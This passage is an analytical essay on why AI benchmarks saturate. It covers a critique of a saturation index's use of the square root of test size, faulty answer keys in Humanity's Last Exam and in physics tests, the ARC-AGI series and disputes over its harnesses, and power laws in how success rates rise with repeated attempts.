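The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by the word. We might still call a mathematician who works slowly and proves deep theorems more intelligent than someone who picks up card games quickly.

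Kim and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that efficiency does not show what a system has learned. Two systems may fail at first and succeed later, one by changing the part of its plan that the evidence contradicted and the other by making new guesses until one works. They propose changing a task in a controlled way and observing whether the system's behaviour changes to match. In ls20, after a model has learned how to reshape the key, a researcher could move the object that reshapes it. A model that had understood the object's role would look for it in its new place, while one that had memorised a route would go to the old place.

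## Why benchmarks saturate

When the best models score close together near the top of a test, there are four likely causes. Developers may have had years to tune their models to the test. The test may have too few questions to show the differences that remain. Its answer key may contain so many mistakes that no model can score much higher. Or the models may have mastered the task. More than one cause can apply at once, and the remedies differ. For example, fresh questions help if models have memorised the old ones, but not if they can do the task.

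In a 2022 paper in *Nature Communications*, Ott and colleagues found that saturation was already common across AI benchmarks. According to Akhtar and colleagues, that paper did not define saturation numerically or investigate its causes. They attempt both in their own study of 60 language-model benchmarks.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports where major developers had published test results. They kept text-only tests that appeared in at least five reports and had current leaderboards, then added others, such as tests in several languages, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size and who wrote the questions.

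Their index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n_eff]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R is the gap in units of noise. If the models tie, R is zero and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.7 or more high, and 0.9 or more very high.

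In this formula, n_eff is the effective number of questions. An ordinary standard error uses the actual number, *n*, but the study uses √n. Suppose a test has 198 questions, the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 90%. The square root of 198 is about 14.1, which gives a standard error of 10.2 points. R is then 4 / 10.2, or 0.39, and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With all 198 questions in the formula, the standard error would be 2.7 points, R would be 1.47 and the index would be 0.11, which counts as low.

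Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have almost no measurable noise. The choice has some merit, because leaderboards also contain errors that don't shrink as a test gets longer, such as differences between harnesses. But the square root is a severe correction, since it treats a test of 1,000 questions as if it had 32.

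The next table shows how much this matters for five benchmarks that the paper discusses. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies the same formula to the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
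| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from highly saturated to not saturated at all. Its first- and fifth-ranked models are 2.9 ordinary standard errors apart, a gap most researchers would accept as real.

Checks by Akhtar and colleagues also show that the saturation categories depend on how the index is calculated. When they replaced √n with n, the number of questions, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. When they ignored test size altogether, 14 did, and when they used the third-best model instead of the fifth, 29 did. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The study is a reasonable guide to which tests are more saturated than others, but its count of 29 benchmarks with high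 or very high saturation, 14 of them very high, depends heavily on the square root. Using n instead can only lower the index, so it could reduce that count but not increase it.

### Time and exposure

Akhtar and colleagues think benchmarks saturate with repeated use because developers fit their models to them. The longer developers do this with a benchmark, the closer together its top scores should be.

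Older benchmarks in the study are slightly more often saturated. Saturation is high or very high for 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. This 11.6-point difference is not statistically significant, because with about 20 benchmarks in each group, chance alone would typically move it by about 16 points.

Even a clear trend would not show that exposure was responsible. More generations of models have taken an older test, so its scores would have risen further even if no developer had ever tuned a model to it. If exposure matters, the more popular of two tests of the same age should saturate first. After allowing for age, Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.22 between saturation and the number of citations, which would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The correlation with appearances in developers' reports was 0.05. This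 is weak evidence against exposure as the main cause, because most of the benchmarks in the study were popular, leaving few neglected ones for comparison.

If exposure to the questions drives saturation, keeping them secret should also slow it. Akhtar and colleagues found no such effect, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private, too few to show whether secrecy helps. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

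Age explains several other apparent differences. English-only benchmarks are saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they are also 16 months older on average. The 40 benchmarks with known faults, such as leaked items or wrong answers, are saturated more often than the 20 without, but they are almost 21 months older, and people have had longer to find their faults. Tests with free-form answers are no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Only expert authorship seems to help, since expert-written benchmarks are less saturated than others of a similar age.

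Akhtar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model using all these properties, and it explained 88% of the variation in the index. That fit is suspiciously good for 60 benchmarks and a long list of properties, because such a model can fit chance variation in the sample as well as the real pattern. Age and test size had the most consistent effects.

### Too few questions

A finding that larger tests have lower index values partly reflects how the index is calculated. If two models score 94% and 90%, the index is 0.90 on a test with 100 questions but 0.34 on one with 10,000, even though the gap between the scores is the same.

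Distinguishing a model that scores 94% from one that scores 90%, with the usual 95% confidence, takes about 350 questions, and distinguishing 95% from 94% takes about 4,000. Fewer are enough if the two models tend to fail the same questions, because much of the chance variation then cancels out. Many well-known tests have a few hundred questions or fewer, because paying specialists to write hard ones is expensive. On such a test, the top models can become statistically indistinguishable even though one of them still makes noticeably fewer mistakes.

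A larger test makes scores more precise, but does not by itself prevent saturation. If the new questions are as easy for the models as the old ones, scores stay near the top and the added precision only helps measure very small differences. The highest achievable score also stays the same if the new questions contain errors at the same rate as the old ones.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 6.5% of the answers in a multiple-choice key are wrong. A solver that always picks the correct option scores 93.5%, because it disagrees with the key on those questions. A model that scores 96% must have matched some of the wrong answers, whether from memory, by luck or by making the same mistake as the question's author.

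Researchers have released a re-annotated version of MMLU called MMLU-Redux. If 6.5% of MMLU's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%, less than two points above the 92% that OpenAI's o1 scored in 2024.

Mistakes in the answer key matter little while models are weak, but they account for a growing share of failures as models improve. Suppose 10% of a test's questions are faulty and every model fails them. A model that solves half of the other questions fails 55% of the test, and faulty questions account for about 18% of its failures. A model that solves 98% of the other questions fails about 12% of the test, and faulty questions account for about 85% of its failures.

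Humanity's Last Exam is a severe example. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts and AI models check all 2,500 questions. Two teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty ones, and another group chose between the proposals. The researchers passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. More than 668 of the original answers may have been correct, since some revisions may have changed only the worked solution, and a question could be left as uncertain if nobody on the project had the right expertise.

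Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong. If their scores on the other questions barely changed, roughly a quarter of the exam had such an error, and the highest achievable score on the original would be near 75%. The 65% that Claude Fable 5.1 reached in September 2026 is much closer to that than to 100%. This estimate is rough, and it comes from Zhai and colleagues, who have an interest in the result because they work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are tested on the exam. But other audits also found high error rates. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

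*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* gave GPT-5.6 Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 physics questions without images. The grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed these failures and attributed 86 to the question or its answer key, four to the grader and only eight to the model.

One of the faulty questions concerns the angles between four stars as seen by two observers. It asks for the value of (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between a pair of stars. The answer key gives −√2, but the ratio can't be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1. The model's answer, 2 − √2, is correct. Whoever wrote the question made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic.

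After the researchers removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of the rise comes from dividing by fewer questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be about 82%. The rise therefore adds no evidence to the physicists' verdict that the 86 questions are faulty, and that verdict is less certain than it may appear from the numbers. When two project reviewers judged the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third review settled the rest. The two reviewers could also see a preliminary review written by an AI model.

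The better evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the theory of solids and liquids. Experts checked every question, not just those the model had failed. They repaired 29, dropped one, and kept the same grading procedure. After these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Correcting a benchmark's errors raises the highest score a model can achieve, but it may not restore the benchmark's ability to distinguish between models. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14 after correction. That comparison favours GPT-5.6 Sol, because the researchers checked only the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, and because Gemini had no tools. On CMT-Benchmark, where they checked every question, the lead fell from 10.5 points to 9.2.

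Graders make mistakes too, even when the key is right. In PHYBench, a set of physics exercises, one question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The grading program gave zero to the answer P/(3√6) because the key has √6P/18. The two are equal, but the program compares how the expressions are written. Such errors explain 40 of the 56 PHYBench questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed. The model's score was 26.5% before the corrections and 90.2% after.

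### When the model is more reliable than the key

Experts wrote these keys, but Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, found a case where an expert's answer no longer beats a model's, as is usually assumed. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Some came from private research notes, but more often the contributor took a calculation from a recent paper and changed it enough that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. For example, one problem moves a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 failed it because they used the five-dimensional formulas.

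*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to solve nearly 90% of the finished set. To find where the model had gone wrong, the researchers gave it the experts' solutions for comparison. Its response attributed the mistakes to the experts, according to *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (果壳, 2026), an article from a Chinese science outlet. The experts checked their solutions and corrected subtle errors in several of them, and each corrected answer matched Astra's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50.

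The corrections changed the verdict on about four problems, and Astra failed one. If experts err on 8% of such problems and the model errs on 2%, and their errors are independent, then about four out of five of the model's answers that a developer marks wrong using the experts' key will be correct.

The researchers rechecked only the problems on which the model and the answer key disagreed, so an error that both had made would have gone unnoticed. This matters less than it would on a multiple-choice test, because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess and two separate calculations rarely produce the same wrong one. Other reasons for caution are that Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, that two problems did not specify every convention, and that details may have leaked because some contributors used AI tools while working out their solutions.

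Astra failed only one problem, which every other model also failed. The task is to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution plays on the wording of the question. It is debatable whether this failure shows a limit of the models or of the test, but it changes the score by only one problem in 50.

### When saturation means that a task is solved

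Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news. If a test validly measures a clearly defined ability, and the best models score near its ceiling, they have probably mastered that ability. Saturation becomes a problem when the scores converge for some other reason, such as noise.

Three kinds of evidence help to show whether models have mastered a task. If they have, they should do about as well on new questions of the same kind. Most of their remaining failures should come from faults in the test. They should also succeed on nearly every attempt.

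Even after corrections to the answer key, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 91% of the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam at least once in four attempts, but only 79% on average. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also found patterns in its failures. In one problem, the model correctly worked out the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in every attempt, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers themselves. In others, the model used a sound result where that result doesn't apply. The many errors in the original key had made these real weaknesses hard to see.

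GPT-6 Astra's result on TheoPhysEval comes closer to mastery. The problems were new, the disputed answers favoured the model, and the contributors had not chosen problems to suit or trip up any particular system. A single run is weak evidence of consistency, but 49 successes in one attempt each leave little room for failure. Astra has still mastered only a quite narrow kind of task, calculations that someone has already formulated and that have a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist reaches this stage only after choosing a theory, asking a good question of it and turning the question into something that can be calculated.

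The saturation index would not show that TheoPhysEval was saturated for the best model before it was published. GLM 5.3, the fifth of the five systems in the study, solved 21 of the 50 problems, so the gap between first and fifth is 56 percentage points and the index is almost zero. TheoPhysEval is still useful for comparing cheaper models. The index depends on which models are on the leaderboard, and Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point when they say that no fixed score marks the moment of saturation.

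The usual remedy for a saturated test is to replace old questions with new ones. This deals with memorised answers, but it doesn't help when models have mastered the task, and each new batch of questions introduces new mistakes. LiveBench replaces its questions regularly but still has one of the highest values on the index, with the top models bunched at around 79%. Because these scores are well short of 100%, Akhtar and colleagues think the models are more likely to have stagnated than to have mastered the task.

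Writing harder questions delays saturation for longer, but only while people can still write them. Suvrat Raju, the physicist who started TheoPhysEval, told a colloquium in September 2026 that leading models could solve about 60% of its problems, and the score had passed that long before the paper came out in October. Raju doesn't plan a second edition. According to Raju, quoted in 果壳, the contributors had already handed over their hardest problems, and anything beyond well-defined calculations that people can do is an open research question. A model can be asked such a question, but it doesn't work as a test because there is no known answer to check against.

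Epoch AI's trial with unsolved Erdős problems avoids the need for known answers in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm a solution that no human has found. No such program can check a new description of nature in theoretical physics, whether a physicist or a model proposes it.

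## What happened to the tests built to resist saturation

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that knowledge and practice would help as little as possible. If benchmarks saturate mainly because developers fit their models to them, these tests should have lasted longer than others. The first, released in 2019, did last longer, with language models scoring close to zero on it for years. The second lasted about a year. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* called both effectively saturated. The third test came out that month, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it under one of two official test conditions.

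| Test | Released | Early result | Best result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 98.5%, five models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3%, OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26%, frontier models at launch | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the harness |

Larger language models made almost no progress on the first test. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), recalls that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The best score on the MMLU exam roughly doubled over the same years. A single general ability could explain both results only if the puzzles were much harder for models than university exam questions, although people find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the original private puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them.

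Programs built for the puzzles did better than the language models of the time. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Then reasoning models arrived, and o3 reached 75.7% in December 2024 after training on the public puzzles. Five models from three companies now have exactly 98.5% in *Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores. They probably all fail the same one or two puzzles, which may be faulty.

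### Harder puzzles in a familiar format

ARC-AGI-2 uses the same coloured grids with more complex rules. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two members of the public had solved it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took o3's low score as a sign of how little models had really improved. It recommended the ARC-AGI leaderboards as the best available measure of progress towards general intelligence. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% (ARC Prize, 2025).

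Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) suspect in *ARC Prize 2025* that part of this progress was *knowledge-dependent overfitting*. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private test set exposes it. A private set is less likely to expose knowledge-dependent overfitting, because its puzzles resemble the public ones and the model has absorbed the general style of both. For example, a model that has practised "recolour the largest shape" and "extend each line until it hits a wall" already knows both parts of a new private puzzle that combines them.

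Their evidence is the run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's colour names unprompted. They say they cannot measure how much such familiarity adds to a score.

They also claim more broadly that AI can reliably automate tasks if the model's training data covers the necessary knowledge and the task provides feedback that a program can check. ARC-AGI puzzles meet the second condition, which is close to Wei's verifier's law. A solver can write its guess at the rule as a short program, run it on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs. If any result differs, the guess is wrong. Chollet and colleagues call a procedure that repeats this a *refinement loop*. One such loop, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. So although the test was meant to measure how systems handle novelty, the examples in each puzzle let solvers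 partly check their answers.

The first condition is a more debatable difference between AI and people. Chollet and colleagues write that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the same way, but people also reason much better about subjects they know.

Some systems can solve a few ARC puzzles with very little prior knowledge. CompressARC, a tiny neural network, starts from random numbers and trains only on the one puzzle it has to solve. It scored 20% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program without any neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Its designers gave it pattern-matchers for basic ideas such as objects, so it also starts with some prior knowledge.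 By Chollet's definition, systems like these might count as more intelligent than a frontier model, relative to what they started with. But all the scores near the top come from systems with enormous amounts of earlier training.

### The offline contests

The foundation also runs a yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Contestants submit a complete system that must solve the puzzles on limited hardware without internet access. The final score comes from 120 puzzles that no commercial model has received, so they cannot have leaked through an AI company's servers.

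The best score on those puzzles was 24.03% in 2025. The winning team, NVARC, generated large numbers of practice puzzles and used *test-time training*, in which the system briefly trains its network on a new puzzle's examples before it answers. In 2026, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and three other teams also passed the foundation's 85% target.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses an open-weight language model, compressed to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs that try to capture its rule. A later step inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather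 than any single idea.

These results nearly rule out leaked puzzles as the reason ARC-AGI-2 saturated, but practice on similar puzzles, which NVARC had used openly, could still be the reason. Frieder's system also depended on writing and testing programs, a skill that developers have trained intensively because programs are easy to check.

### What went wrong in the first games

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions, and the leading models' skill at the first two tests hardly helped them. ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier models scored 0.26% at launch. This result would fit the idea that high scores on the puzzles came mostly from familiarity with the format. But the games also required skills that the puzzles had not, such as exploring and remembering, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation.

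For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May 2026, the foundation examined 160 recorded attempts by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It wrote a winning strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and then checked the findings by hand. Three patterns stood out:

- *Seeing an effect without finding the rule.* In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined them into a plan to turn the container and then pour, which would have reproduced the target picture.
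- *Mistaking the game for a familiar one.* GPT-5.5 played ls20, the game with the key and the exit, as if it were Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a bat.
- *Winning a level without understanding it.* In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

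The two models also failed in different ways. Opus quickly settled on a theory and acted on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 sometimes named the right idea but did not commit to it. In one game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### Two ways to run the same test

OpenAI thought the foundation's harness caused some of these failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics, but in July it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains what the company found when it looked through the model's attempts.

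The model reasons privately before each move, and the harness deleted this reasoning right after the move. On the next move, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A game screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. By move 100, the model could no longer see how the game had started.

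OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from move to move. The other, *compaction*, summarises a long history that the harness would otherwise have cut off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move.

This casts doubt on part of the foundation's May diagnosis. GPT-5.5 moved from one theory to the next, as we would expect if it kept losing its earlier reasoning. Opus's mistake in ka59 is harder to explain by lost reasoning, because Opus carried its wrong theory into the next level.

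OpenAI argues that a test should run its models the way it trained them and the way customers use them. The foundation defends its own harness on the grounds that it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It adds that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply to OpenAI. Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that these settings differ between companies, which could make comparisons unfair, but considers this acceptable as long as the foundation reports the settings.

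The foundation now publishes both kinds of score. In the *Standard* harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter* preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and compacts long histories.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
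| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |

The estimate for Sol comes from a note on the published scorecard, quoted by intenex, a commenter on the forum Hacker News. It matters because many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI's best score rose sharply in both harnesses between July and September, from 7.8% to 62.7% in one and from roughly 30% to 99.9% in the other.

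### Which score belongs to the model

TNW points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW concludes that the software around the model mattered more than the reasoning.

But Sol scored only about 30% with the same kind of software. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games, so the rise from about 30% to 99.9% must come from Astra itself. Astra also improved without reasoning effort, which is odd because it had no hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction or a fuller record of the game may explain that gain.

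A custom harness can raise a model's score sharply. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as a program, test its predictions against the moves so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the official one. The higher score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. They had also decided in advance how the model should learn a game, so the score partly reflects their own intelligence.

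Such methods may not carry over to new games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness designed around a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

Each of these scores reflects both the model and its harness, and the best one to use depends on what we want to compare. The people who set the human baseline kept their memory between moves, so the Provider Adapter is fairer for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is more informative for comparing models with one another, because their Provider Adapter scores are now within a few points. In December, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness and trailed it by about two in the Provider Adapter. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore saturated in the Provider Adapter but still separates the leading models in the Standard harness.

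### How the later systems won

In September, Astra did much of what Zeng and colleagues had built into their harness, without being prompted to. ARC Prize reports that in the Standard harness, Astra wrote notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it had made up for the games. In a game with arms of different colours that grow and shrink, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note listed where to click on the screen for each operation. Earlier models had written similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and held more information.

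Astra went further in a separate trial where it could run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check those predictions against the game. The human players had no such tools, so the foundation attributes the result to the model and its software together.

These methods address the failures from May. The shorthand states what each action does and how to use it, which Opus had failed to work out in cd82. Checking predictions against the game would expose a false theory like the one about teleporting. A model also can't score 99.9% by winning the easy first levels through a misunderstanding, because later levels count for more.

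In the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. That baseline is demanding. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the estimate is consistent with the foundation's finding that fewer than half of attempts at the public games reached the end.

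The foundation had expected AI systems might need many more moves than people, even in the games they finished. It still sees this in brute-force approaches, but the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood its mechanics, generally played about as efficiently as a person.

Smaller models can also do well with the right method. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first prize of the year for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose small open-weight model played by writing and running Python code. The same team won the final contest with a score of 72.56%. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, tests a theory about the game with a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs in files, which remain available when its context fills up. Its network does not train on the test games, so everything it learns about a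 game is in its files and current context.

Both contest scores are higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, although Astra is a far more capable model. The comparison is rough because the games were different and the contest systems could run code, but it fits OpenAI's point that how a player remembers can matter as much as how well it reasons.

### What people conclude from the record

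The foundation calls Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do but says it is not claiming artificial general intelligence (AGI). It had said at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. Its games are small, follow fixed rules and have a definite way to win, unlike most real-world situations. By December, according to Faisal, the foundation was comparing the games with that year's AI proofs in mathematics, including one of the Riemann hypothesis. It argued that both draw on the same abilities to acquire goals, plan, remember and explore.

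intenex goes further, calling the original harness unreasonable and arguing that if a better one lets a model get a nearly perfect score, the two together are "effectively AGI", at least in the sense of passing this famous test. But a test can rule out general intelligence without being able to confirm it. The forum post about o3 had described ARC-AGI-2 this way, saying that a system that failed it was not AGI but that passing it proved nothing. On that reading, the events of 2026 removed an argument against general intelligence in AI but left the question open.

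gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes the first reaction of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of AI hype, who said Astra appeared to be a genuine advance but wanted to see more. Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated by Astra's notes. The notes suggest that such models help, but they don't show that designers have to build them in, because Astra invented its shorthand itself.

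Systems did well on private puzzles without internet access, and on games whose mechanics differed from those of the public games. This record is easier to explain if AI improves where answers can be checked than if high scores mostly reflect test items in the training data, which is hard to square with these results. Software can check immediately whether a player has completed a level, so a developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a system on them, and nobody could tell from the scores.

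The scores of some weaker models are another reason for caution about general ability. In the foundation's table, Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81%. These models may have played the games in the less favourable harness. Even so, a score of around 80% on the grid puzzles is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can explore an unfamiliar game on a similar grid. The leading models do well on both, perhaps because they are more general or because their developers trained them on more kinds of task.

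The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas and not just apply known ones. This may be harder to score, because the earlier tests each had a hidden answer or a winning position, and a new idea has neither. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. But most people would probably find it difficult to invent something new on request, so a system that scores low may be no worse at it than they are.

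## Why gains on hard new problems take so much computing

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7% of the ARC-AGI-1 test with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. With more attempts it failed about half as often, but it used 172 times as much computing. The computing that a model uses while it answers, rather than during training, is called *test-time compute*. Training also takes more computing on problems that a model rarely solves, and in both cases the amount depends largely on how rare the successes are.

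### How many attempts a rare success takes

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 10 tries on average needs seven tries for a better than even chance of solving it at least once. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 693 for an even chance and about 4,600 for a 99% chance.

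Repeated attempts can make a weak model look much stronger, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software tasks, in one attempt. With 250 attempts per task, it solved 56% at least once, while the best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Extra attempts can also save money. Five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per task with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

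Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of a sample of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH with one attempt at each, and 57% with 10,000. The verifier for MATH checks only the final answer, which is often a small whole number, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses. On CodeContests, a programming test, neither this model nor the larger Pythia models solved any problems, even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

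If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, every 693 attempts halve the chance that the problem remains unsolved. Progress on whole benchmarks is much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the mix of easier and harder problems. Suppose half of a benchmark's problems have a success rate below 1 in 10, a quarter below 1 in 100, an eighth below 1 in 1,000, and so on. After *k* attempts, the model has solved most of the problems with a success rate well above 1/*k* and few of those with a rate well below it. Roughly half of the problems therefore remain unsolved after 10 attempts, a quarter after 100 and an eighth after 1,000, so each halving takes ten times as many attempts.

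This is a power law. The failure rate falls in proportion to k^−b, where *b* is about 0.3 because 10^−0.3 is about one half. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large *k* and under mild conditions, a benchmark follows such a law exactly when the density of its problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). If success rates are spread evenly from zero upwards, *b* is 1 and doubling the attempts halves the failures. A smaller *b* means that more problems have success rates near zero. When they tested Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, failures fell exponentially on each problem and as a power law on average, and success rates were concentrated near zero, as the theory requires.

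With an exponent of 0.3, reducing failures from 50% to 3% takes four halvings, or 10,000 times as many attempts. If the model stops whenever it solves a problem, most of those attempts go to the few problems it is worst at. The formula may overestimate the number of attempts needed, because it assumes that each one starts from scratch. A model that can read its failed attempts, or the error messages they produced, may do better on the next one.

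### Choosing among the attempts

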